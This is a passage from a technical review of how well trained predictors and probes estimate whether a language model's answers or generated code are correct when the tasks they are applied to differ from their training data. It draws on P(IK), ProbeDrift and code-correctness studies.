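The second predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions together. Only GSM8K was absent from both training sets.

### Ranking and probabilities on each task

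These are the results for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters:

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trivia only | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

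Both measures count a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right, so even a perfect predictor would not get a Brier score of zero. If 18 of 30 answers were right, the ideal prediction is 0.6, but the question counts as a 1, so that prediction has a squared error of 0.16.

The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic questions even better than it ranked trivia. This may be weak evidence of transfer in general, because 622 × 363 − 596 is visibly harder than 4 plus 9, and a predictor that reads only the question can use that cue. The probabilities transferred much less well. The Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, and it fell to 0.042 once arithmetic was in the training set. Better ranking accounts for some of that drop, but recalibrating on a few graded arithmetic answers could probably have achieved part of it.

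On LAMBADA, both the predictor's ranking and its probabilities failed. Its AUROC of 0.606 is not far above guessing, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The Brier score was so high because the predictor's scores were uniformly low. For example, if the model knew 70% of the answers and the predictor gave every passage a score of 0.23, the Brier score would be 0.43. Recalibration would correct the general level of the scores but leave the AUROC at 0.606.

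The LAMBADA result is also some evidence against the idea that answer length is what limits transfer. LAMBADA's answers are single words, which are more like trivia answers than a Python function is, yet this task had the lowest AUROC. It differs from trivia mainly in the question, which is a piece of narrative and doesn't ask for a fact. Broader training raised the AUROC to 0.853, so success on LAMBADA can be predicted from the passage alone, but training on trivia hadn't produced a predictor that could do this.

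The Python result lies between these two. Its Brier score of 0.164 is better than the 0.194 for arithmetic, although the ranking is far worse. Brier scores are hard to compare between tasks with different base rates. The trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA questions also came after ten solved examples, while the Python prompts had no examples and began with part of a program. The trivia-trained predictor was therefore tested on a new subject and a new layout at the same time, so we can't tell which made it perform worse.

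### How far broader training helped

The broader training included arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, so the large improvements on these three tasks in the table are not evidence of transfer. They show that one predictor can handle several tasks if it has seen examples of each. Both measures also improved slightly on TriviaQA after the broader training.

GSM8K is the only real test of whether training on a variety of tasks helps on a task the predictor has never seen. Adding other tasks to the trivia training raised the predictor's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, about twice as far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But one of the added tasks was arithmetic, which is closely related to word problems. Kadavath and colleagues do not report results with each added task left out in turn, so the gain could come from variety in general or mostly from the arithmetic.

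The earlier *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) had a cleaner design for this question. It trained a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right, for a system that finds answers in a passage of text. One version trained on 3,200 examples from one dataset, SQuAD. The other trained on 1,600 from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, and the test mixed SQuAD with a third. Both versions had the same number of examples, so the amount of data could not explain a difference between them. The study also varied which datasets it used as the second and third. But all its tasks were question answering, so the training and test data differed much less than trivia and Python do.

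### Scores that were too low, and then too high

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly too low on the new tasks. A user who accepted only answers with high scores would have sent many good answers for checking needlessly, but would have let few errors through. Kadavath and colleagues don't explain why the scores were too low. The predictor may have learned to give low scores to obscure trivia questions, and text unlike any trivia question may have had a similar effect. A changed base rate can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would have left the AUROC near 0.864 on every task.

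On GSM8K, the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident, while the broader one was overconfident. Calibration improved overall, but overconfidence is usually the more harmful mistake because it leads people to accept wrong answers. No fixed correction would have suited both predictors, since raising every score would have helped the trivia-trained one but made the broader one worse.

Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K Brier scores need careful interpretation. The model failed most of these problems and P(IK) was low for them, so easy predictions of failure dominate the average. If the model knew one problem in ten, predicting 0.10 for every problem would give a Brier score of 0.09, better than both figures in the table. The rise in AUROC is therefore better evidence of improvement than the fall in the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.121. Known problems were so rare that, for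 some charts, the researchers lowered the cut-off for counting a problem as known from half of the model's answers being right to a quarter.

### What the score responded to

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained the answer, even though the training questions came without supporting text. The table doesn't show this result. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Over many TriviaQA questions, short articles raised the score more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

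Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K. Scores rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution, and they rose more consistently for the predictor with broader training. That predictor gave lower scores to hints that led to a wrong answer than to hints that led to the right one, but its scores for the wrong hints were still too high. Hints from a different problem lowered the score. P(IK) therefore reflected more than the topic of a trivia question, even though it transferred unevenly.

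The comparison of two similar models mentioned earlier tested whether P(IK) measured what a particular model could do or how hard a question was for any model. Both models had 12 billion parameters but different training data, and Kadavath and colleagues looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on the other's. Each model's average was higher on its own questions, but only by about 0.06. Most of the score seems to reflect difficulty that the two models share, and the cues for difficulty in trivia may not exist in code.

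### Larger models and extra samples

The study compared models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks generally rose with size, and calibration also tended to improve, though it remained very poor on LAMBADA. GSM8K was so hard that the study tested only the largest model on it, so there is no comparison across sizes for word problems.

Not every predictor improved with model size. The same paper tested the entropy of 200 sampled answers per question, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the AUROC of this score fell as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but often in many different ways, so variety was no longer a sign of error.

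Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem with P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer. Showing the model five of its own samples helped it judge short answers, but helped less on HumanEval and GSM8K, where the answers are long. A likely reason is that agreement is easy to spot among short answers, whereas two correct programs may hardly share a line. P(True) was still informative on the long tasks, since the answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers in general.

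### How much the result means for newer models

The 2022 study shows that a predictor can be well calibrated on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.864, and be close to useless on another task with one-word answers. This one case rules out the assumption that success on short questions always carries over, and newer models don't change that. The sizes of the effects are less certain because they come from a single family of models that Anthropic never released, and Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) note in *No Answer Needed* that the researchers published no code for repeating the work. Later question-only probes on open models also transfer badly from trivia to GSM8K, although *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes trained on mathematics and code can predict success on those tasks.

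The tasks have also become much easier for the best models. Skuse reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K just over two years after the benchmark's release, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example of a benchmark that no longer separates the best models. The Brier score on GSM8K, once dominated by easy predictions of failure, would now mostly reflect easy predictions of success. Anyone repeating the experiment with a current model would need harder problems to get enough wrong answers.

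Apart from a brief side experiment, the tests also used models trained only to predict text, which few people use directly. The models behind chat products get further training to follow instructions and please users. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after such training and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average while ECE rose by 13.1%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. Models of all sizes trained only on text were well calibrated when they answered directly, but reinforcement learning often disrupted this calibration, and so did reasoning step by step on mathematics problems. They explain the second failure by arguing that a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.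 P(IK) has the same problem on GSM8K, because it has to predict the outcome before the reasoning starts.

These two studies concern a model's own confidence, and a trained predictor like P(IK) can learn from the new model's graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues found in the side experiment that using the same temperature of 2.5 on three tests largely repaired a chat-style model's calibration, but they warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

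Newer models show the same pattern as in arithmetic, where the predictor still ranks answers well but its probabilities become inaccurate. Xiao and colleagues trained their correctness model on answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was almost the same as that of the TriviaQA-trained model described earlier, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031. This predictor reads the answer as well as the question, and both datasets test factual knowledge, so the result is closer to the easier tests in the 2022 experiment than to LAMBADA or Python.

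## Probes tested at increasing distance from their training data

Each test of P(IK) went from trivia to only one other task, so it could show that a predictor failed but not how different a task could be before the predictor failed. Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift to measure this for probes. They trained over 2,000 probes, varying how closely the training data resembled the test data. Apart from one side experiment, every probe got 1,800 training examples, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them.

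### Five kinds of training data

ProbeDrift tests probes on six datasets. Three have short answers, averaging about two words: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The other three have longer outputs, averaging 38 words, or about a sentence or short paragraph: PubmedQA (questions about biomedical research) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

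For each test set, Stacey and colleagues trained probes in five settings, which they meant to be progressively further from the test data:

| Setting | Training data for the four question-answering tests | Training data for the two summary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Other examples from the test dataset | Other examples from the test dataset |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets |
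| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (long answers to medical questions) | SamSum (summaries of chats) |
| Several datasets, different task | SamSum, XSum, CNN/DailyMail | SciQ, TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, MedQUAD |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

The names of the settings are a little misleading. MedQUAD counts as the "same task" as TriviaQA because both consist of questions and answers, but a paragraph of medical advice has little in common with a two-word trivia answer. For the short-answer tests, the training data in the last three settings contains no short answers. These results therefore measure whether a probe trained on longer text works on short answers, while most users need to know the reverse. Only the summary tests in the fourth setting use probes trained mainly on short answers, which appear in four of the six training sets.

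Length, subject and difficulty also change together from one setting to the next, so a fall in performance can't be attributed to any one of them. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge this, and averaging over several test sets only partly helps.

### Results on short answers

Stacey and colleagues measured correctness mainly with AlignScore, a small language model that scores from 0 to 1 how well each output agrees with the reference answer. They tested only how well the probes ranked outputs by correctness, using the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect), so the results don't show whether the probes stayed calibrated.

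These are the averages over the three short-answer tests for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Predictor | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
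| Distance-based hybrid | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer and last-layer probes are small neural networks that take hidden states as input. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) introduced the attention-based probe in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. This probe uses token probabilities and attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) proposed the hybrid in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. The hybrid combines sequence probability with a probe that measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of good training answers.

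Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every column. On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat it only on the dataset the probe was trained on, by 0.06, and lost about half of its PRR in the three most distant settings. Among the trained methods, only the hybrid beat sequence probability under any shift, by 0.02 in the leave-one-out setting. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, sequence probability scored 0.64, and the middle-layer probe scored 0.58 even on the dataset it was trained on.

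The scores don't fall steadily from left to right. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on MedQUAD alone than after training on three sets of summaries, so variety in the training data may matter more than a shared task. But each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary more between runs when the test data is further from the training data. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with five random seeds, on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. After training on a different task, the average PRR was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the single run they had reported. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.05, or 0.10 on SciQ alone. The gap between 0.26 and 0.35 could therefore be partly chance, but the fall from 0.63 is too large for chance to explain.

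Llama has 8 billion parameters and Gemma has 9 billion, and the study's other models are no larger. It is uncertain whether probes on much larger models are equally fragile.

### Results on longer outputs

On the three tests with longer outputs, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.32 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.03 in the leave-one-out setting, and to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04 in the other three settings. Untrained methods also did poorly on these tests. Sequence probability scored −0.01, and none of the eight others that Stacey and colleagues tried on this model scored above 0.10. Ready-made probes from Obeso and colleagues, designed for long text, also performed at chance.

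The two summary tests in the fourth setting are the closest ProbeDrift comes to testing a move from short answers to longer text. The probe's PRR fell from 0.32 to 0.12 on XSum and from 0.24 to 0.05 on CNN/DailyMail. When GPT-5 rather than AlignScore marked the outputs, PRR fell much less on XSum, from 0.38 to 0.29, but still fell sharply on CNN/DailyMail, from 0.25 to 0.08. XSum's summaries average 21 words and CNN/DailyMail's 54, so longer outputs may make transfer harder, but two datasets are too few to establish this. Besides being longer, a good summary has to agree with the article in the prompt, whereas a trivia answer usually has to come from what the model learned in training.

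### What happens to the signal in the hidden states

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset worked even for the test sets on which transferred probes failed. The hidden states therefore still contained the information that the transferred probes needed.

They also reduced the hidden states to the two dimensions that best predicted AlignScore on the training data, and checked whether these dimensions predicted it on the test data. For TriviaQA, the rank correlation was 0.54 when the training data also came from TriviaQA, but about 0.27 in both the leave-one-out and the different-task settings. For PubmedQA, it fell from 0.35 to slightly below zero. The correlation on the training data in the shifted settings was between 0.54 and 0.62, so the dimensions fit the training data but transferred weakly or not at all to the test data.

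Azizian and colleagues tested the same idea more strictly. They took the directions of probes trained on six tasks and used graded answers from a seventh task to find the weighted sum that worked best on it. This combination did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task without this restriction, so that probe relied partly on information the other six directions didn't capture. They also plotted the hidden states and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, so a probe applied to a new task usually receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on. The difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the separation between tasks.

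None of this rules out the common direction that Ying and colleagues argue for, and *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also reports evidence for a shared representation of truthfulness. 1,800 examples may be too few to find it, but more data of the same kind did not reliably help Stacey and colleagues. Their middle-layer probe's PRR on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many examples and was 0.32 with four times as many.

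Probes may also rely partly on a shortcut, the format of the answer. On PubmedQA, Llama sometimes answers with a bare "yes" or "no" and sometimes adds an explanation, and AlignScore scores the bare answers low. A probe can do slightly better by distinguishing the two formats, though Stacey and colleagues found that this was not enough for good performance. The low scores for bare answers may also have hurt sequence probability as a predictor, since one-word answers tend to have a high probability.

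### Design choices that matter only under shift

To study how the design of a probe affects transfer, Stacey and colleagues used a smaller version of ProbeDrift with three test sets: SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. These are averages over six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters:

| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
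| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On the same dataset, the three designs were within 0.04 of each other, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset might choose the last layer or the last token for convenience. On a different task, only the middle-layer average was clearly better than chance. Middle layers worked better for five of the six models, while the smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B, did better with somewhat later layers.

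Averaging may help because the last token's advantage may not carry over to other datasets. With Llama and Gemma, a probe on a random answer token transferred about as well as one on the last token, although it did much worse on the dataset it was trained on. The best position also depends on the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues probed the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model's TriviaQA answers, a probe on these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token.

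Azizian and colleagues reported negative findings, but their main experiments used the fragile combination of the last token and the last layer, so their probes may have transferred worse than necessary. They report similar results at three-quarters of the model's depth, but they did not try averaging.

Papers disagree about which input a probe should use. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that hidden states carry so much information about the subject that a probe is likely to overfit, and they prefer attention weights. But they compared the two on biographies, the same kind of text they had trained their probes on. Stacey and colleagues changed only the probe's input. Attention and middle-layer hidden states did about equally well in the leave-one-out setting. On a different task, hidden states did better, with a PRR of 0.25 against 0.13 for attention to the previous token. Changing the probe's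 architecture made little difference, except that some ways of fitting a linear probe made it much less robust.

The correctness function had the largest effect of all. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on marks from either AlignScore or GPT-5, then used each of them to mark the test outputs as well. For Llama's answers to PubmedQA, the PRRs were:

| Marks used in training | Marks used in testing | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
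|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 did all the marking, a probe trained only on summaries reached 0.46 on biomedical answers, higher than the 0.39 the AlignScore probe reached on its own dataset. The near-total failure on longer outputs therefore depends partly on how AlignScore marks them. In the third row, a probe that predicts GPT-5's marks well is useless for predicting AlignScore's, which shows how little the two markers agree. The choice of marker mattered less on short answers, which are easier to mark. A probe trained on AlignScore's marks had a PRR of 0.35 on a different task under AlignScore's marks, and one trained on GPT-5's marks had 0.36.

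To check which marker was more accurate, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of outputs from each of three datasets, not including PubmedQA, without seeing the automatic marks. On XSum, GPT-5's marks matched the researcher's preferences better than AlignScore's did (0.52 against 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but with so few pairs the margins of error overlap. Using one marker for both training and testing also risks the kind of shared bias described earlier. The 0.46 is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and the training outputs were summaries rather than short answers.

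*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so no answers had to be marked right or wrong. On new kinds of input, these probes detected errors better than probes trained to predict correctness.

### Falling back on sequence probability

Probes do well near their training data and sequence probability does well on all short answers, so a natural hybrid would use the probe for answers close to the training data and sequence probability for distant ones. The hybrid of Vazhentsev and colleagues does the reverse, bringing in the probe for distant answers even though the probe is least reliable there. This may be why its PRR fell from 0.59 to −0.14 when the shift increased.

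Stacey and colleagues reversed the order in a method they call hybrid back-off. It measures how far an answer's hidden state $h$ is from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training hidden states and $\Sigma$ their covariance, so that a deviation counts for more along directions in which the training data hardly vary. The method then ranks this distance among the distances of the training examples. If $R$ is the rank as a fraction, near 0 for the closest and near 1 for the furthest, the weight on sequence probability is

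$$w=\min(1,\;R+0.5),$$

and the probe gets the remaining $1-w$. An answer with $R=0.2$ gets a weight of 0.7 on sequence probability and 0.3 on the probe. Once an answer is further out than half of the training examples, the probe has no influence.

For Llama's short answers, hybrid back-off had a PRR of 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, better than either of its parts. In the three more distant settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, because almost every answer was far enough from the training data that the method stopped using the probe. For Gemma, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, below sequence probability at 0.64. The method therefore does more to protect against a bad probe than to make a good one work further from its training data.

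On longer outputs the method hurt performance, because sequence probability is at chance there. Giving sequence probability at least half the weight reduced Llama's PRR on the same dataset from 0.32 to 0.20, and under shift there was no reliable signal to fall back on. Because the method combines ranks instead of probabilities, it also needs a whole batch of answers before it can score any of them, and its scores would need calibration before being used as a trust predictor.

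Azizian and colleagues tried accepting fewer answers instead, which can reduce the errors caused by a bad ranking. They used conformal prediction, which uses marked examples to set an acceptance threshold meant to limit the share of wrong answers that get through, here to 30%. On unseen tasks, their ordinary probes let through 34% of wrong answers on average. A version of conformal prediction designed for several tasks set a stricter threshold and reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

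### Why earlier papers disagreed

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 probe papers published since 2024. Three did not test their probes under distribution shift. Of the other 13, seven reported that their method beat its baselines on average under shift. No two papers used the same combination of test datasets, and about half tested only one kind of shift.

The papers also used different baselines. A convincing test would compare a new probe with both a score based on token probabilities and a simple probe on a middle layer. By the survey's count, none of the seven papers with positive results included both, though this is slightly unfair to Vazhentsev and colleagues, who did include a middle-layer probe.

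Many of the positive results came from small shifts between training and test data. Shelmanov and colleagues trained their probe on biographies and tested it on seven other subjects, including cities, films and historical events. It beat the model's own claim probabilities on all seven, but the prompts had the same form throughout, and GPT-4o marked all the claims. In ProbeDrift, where Stacey and colleagues changed more than the subject, the same kind of probe's score fell from 0.63 to −0.36. The comparison is a little unfair because they applied the probe to whole answers, and it was built to judge single claims.

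Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only the leave-one-out setting, where one version of their hybrid clearly beat sequence probability on two datasets, SciQ and the multiple-choice MMLU, and was within 0.04 of it on the other three. Their middle-layer probe had a PRR of only 0.09 on SciQ. Stacey and colleagues got 0.57 from a probe of the same name, on the same model and in nearly the same setting. Neither paper explains the difference, which is far larger than the variation between random seeds. Probes can also fail after small shifts. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third, and found that neither its new method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly.

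Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on all the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, so the probes transferred when the baseline was chance. But they did little better than a simple score based on the model's output values for the answer tokens, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a reversed signal is still informative. Someone using a probe on a new task without labeled examples would not know to reverse it.

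The choice of measure can also mislead. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to detect unsupported statements in news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. They reported F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right. On dialogue, a probe trained on news summaries had an F1 of 0.84, only slightly above the 0.79 that random guessing at the best rate gets. A probe trained on dialogue transferred almost completely to news summaries, even though its F1 was lower. It scored 0.67 there, compared with 0.43 for guessing and 0.70 for a probe trained on summaries.

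Their worst result was an F1 of 0.06, for a probe trained on news summaries and tested on restaurant descriptions. This score may understate how well the probe worked, because F1 depends on a fixed cut-off and only 28% of the summaries contained an unsupported statement, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions. A probe that ranked the descriptions well but gave them all low error scores would flag very few of them. Recalibration could fix that, but F1 alone doesn't show whether the probe also ranked the descriptions badly.

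## Predicting whether generated code is correct

None of the ProbeDrift datasets contains code. The 2022 P(IK) experiment tested a trivia-trained predictor on Python functions, but most newer work on code trains a predictor on one set of programming problems and tests it on another. Switching problem sets is a much smaller change than switching from trivia to code, but it can still make a predictor fail, and it reveals what the predictor was detecting.

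### Many valid programs and a few tests

Two correct programs can look very different, so comparing the text of sampled programs is a poor way to tell whether the model is guessing. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compare what the programs do. For each problem, they sample 64 programs and 64 tests from the model and group the programs that give the same output on every test. In one version of the method, the system declines the problem if no group is large enough.

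The system was right to decline a problem if there was a more than 20% chance that three attempts would all fail. When DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote the programs, 72% of refusals on HumanEval's short programming problems were right. For a rule based on the model's token probabilities, the figure was 36%, and four times as many samples raised it only to 37%.

Running the programs can put correct ones in separate groups, because some of the model's tests use invalid inputs. If the task is to compute the *n*-th Fibonacci number and a test sets *n* to −1, one correct program may stop with an error, another may return 0, and a third may call itself until it crashes, even though all three agree on every valid input. Zhou and colleagues therefore discard tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely. They also fitted their thresholds on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and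 applied them to HumanEval. For three of the four models, the share of correct refusals stayed about the same or rose, but for Qwen2.5-Coder it fell from 73% to 41%.

The tests that supply the labels also miss some faults, and MBPP has only three tests per problem. If one in ten passing programs has a hidden fault, regardless of its score, then a calibrated 0.80 probability of passing is only a 0.72 probability of being correct. If hidden faults are more common in some kinds of program, such as those that ignore unusual inputs, the scores also rank programs less accurately by correctness.

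A program can also fail because of one wrong token, such as "<" where "<=" belongs, and averaging token probabilities tends to hide a single doubtful token in a long output. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the average token probabilities of passing and failing programs. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests to HumanEval, the averages were typically above 0.90 for both and differed by only 0.007 to 0.012. In some cases with CodeLlama and QwenCoder, the failing programs had the higher average.

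### Predicting the program and predicting the verdict

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) ran the broadest test of how such predictors transfer. They compared six predictors that never run the code, using two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and they used tests to label each program correct or incorrect. The model then read the problem and one of its own programs and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the program was correct. They call this answer the model's verdict.

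The predictors had two targets. Program correctness means the program passes its tests, and verdict correctness means the model's "Yes" or "No" about the program is right. For example, a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. A developer needs predictions of program correctness to choose which programs to test, and predictions of verdict correctness to decide when to rely on the model's review. The models were mediocre reviewers, with balanced accuracy between 57% and 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect programs rejected.

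Campos and colleagues trained predictors on one of two Python benchmarks and tested them on both. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles from programming contests, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder:

| Target | Predictor | LiveCodeBench only | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench only | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
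|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 |
| Program | Probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Verdict | Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
| Verdict | Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |

For the program target, confidence is the probability of "Yes", a version of P(True). For the verdict target, it is the probability of whichever answer the model gave. The probe is a linear classifier on the hidden state just before the answer.

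The program probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.844 there and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 on that benchmark, so 0.156 of the 0.188 fall came from BigCodeBench being harder to predict and only 0.032 from training on the wrong benchmark. Confidence, which requires no training, fell by almost as much as the probe's score.

In the other direction, the program probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, slightly more than on its own benchmark, and Campos and colleagues count this as successful transfer. But that comparison obscures a real loss, since a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scores 0.844 there. The model's probability of "Yes" scores 0.815, so a user would have done better with this plain confidence measure than with the transferred probe.

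The verdict probe's score fell from 0.699 to 0.480, no better than guessing. A probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.639, so most of the fall came from the verdict probe failing to transfer.

Campos and colleagues don't explain the failure, but their figures suggest a cause. Let $p$ be the share of programs that pass, $y$ the share that the model accepts, and $B$ its balanced accuracy. The model then accepts a fraction

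$$f=y-p\,(2B-1)$$

of the failing programs and $f+2B-1$ of the passing ones. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its programs although only 40% passed, and its balanced accuracy was 58%. By this formula, it accepted about 65% of the failing programs and 82% of the passing ones, so a "Yes" was right only 46% of the time. On LiveCodeBench, a "Yes" was right 76% of the time. A "No" was right about 74% of the time on both. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench had no reason to treat a "Yes" with special suspicion.

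The same calculation gives an even clearer result for gpt-oss. On LiveCodeBench, this model rejected many correct programs, so its "Yes" was right 89% of the time and its "No" only 27%. Trusting every "Yes" and distrusting every "No" would give an AUROC of 0.81 on LiveCodeBench and 0.47 on BigCodeBench, close to the trained probe's 0.829 and 0.478. The probe may have learned little more than to detect which answer the model was about to give, which doesn't help when the two answers are about equally reliable. The match is only approximate because the acceptance rates come from one of the study's three data splits.

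The study reports only rankings, so calibration under these shifts is unknown. Calibration probably got worse, because the pass rate of gpt-oss fell from 80% on LiveCodeBench to 46% on BigCodeBench. If nothing else had changed, the base-rate correction given earlier would lower a calibrated score of 0.90 to 0.65.

### A change of programming language

Campos and colleagues also kept the kind of problem fixed and changed only the language, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data. Averaged over the six pairs of languages, the AUROCs for program correctness were:

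| Model | Predictor | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.119 to a statistically insignificant 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder and disappeared for gpt-oss. This resembles the ProbeDrift results on short answers, where sequence probability was hard to beat once the data changed. Confidence is the safer choice for someone who has no programs in the new language already marked as correct or incorrect.

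A model that reasons before it judges may do better still. In the main experiments, gpt-oss had to answer at once. When Campos and colleagues let it reason first on 498 of its programs, typically for about 1,100 tokens, the AUROC of its "Yes" probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The trained predictors scored higher than that on the language they were trained on, but slightly lower on a new one, between 0.67 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, and the reasoning takes far more compute than a probe.

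### Recognising hard problems or bad programs

All the AUROCs above are pooled, meaning they compare passing and failing programs even when they come from different problems. A predictor can therefore score well just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

The within-problem AUROC compares only programs written for the same problem, and these comparisons have little effect on the pooled AUROC. One of the study's test sets includes 1,646 programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for 208 LiveCodeBench problems. These programs form about 670,000 pairs of a passing and a failing program. Because each problem has at most ten programs, fewer than 1% of the pairs can come from the same problem.

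For program correctness under language shift, pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across the predictors and both models, while within-problem AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64. The within-problem figures mean that, given a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, these predictors would score the correct one higher about six times in ten. Campos and colleagues conclude that such scores are better for deciding which problems need checking than for choosing among several attempts at one problem.

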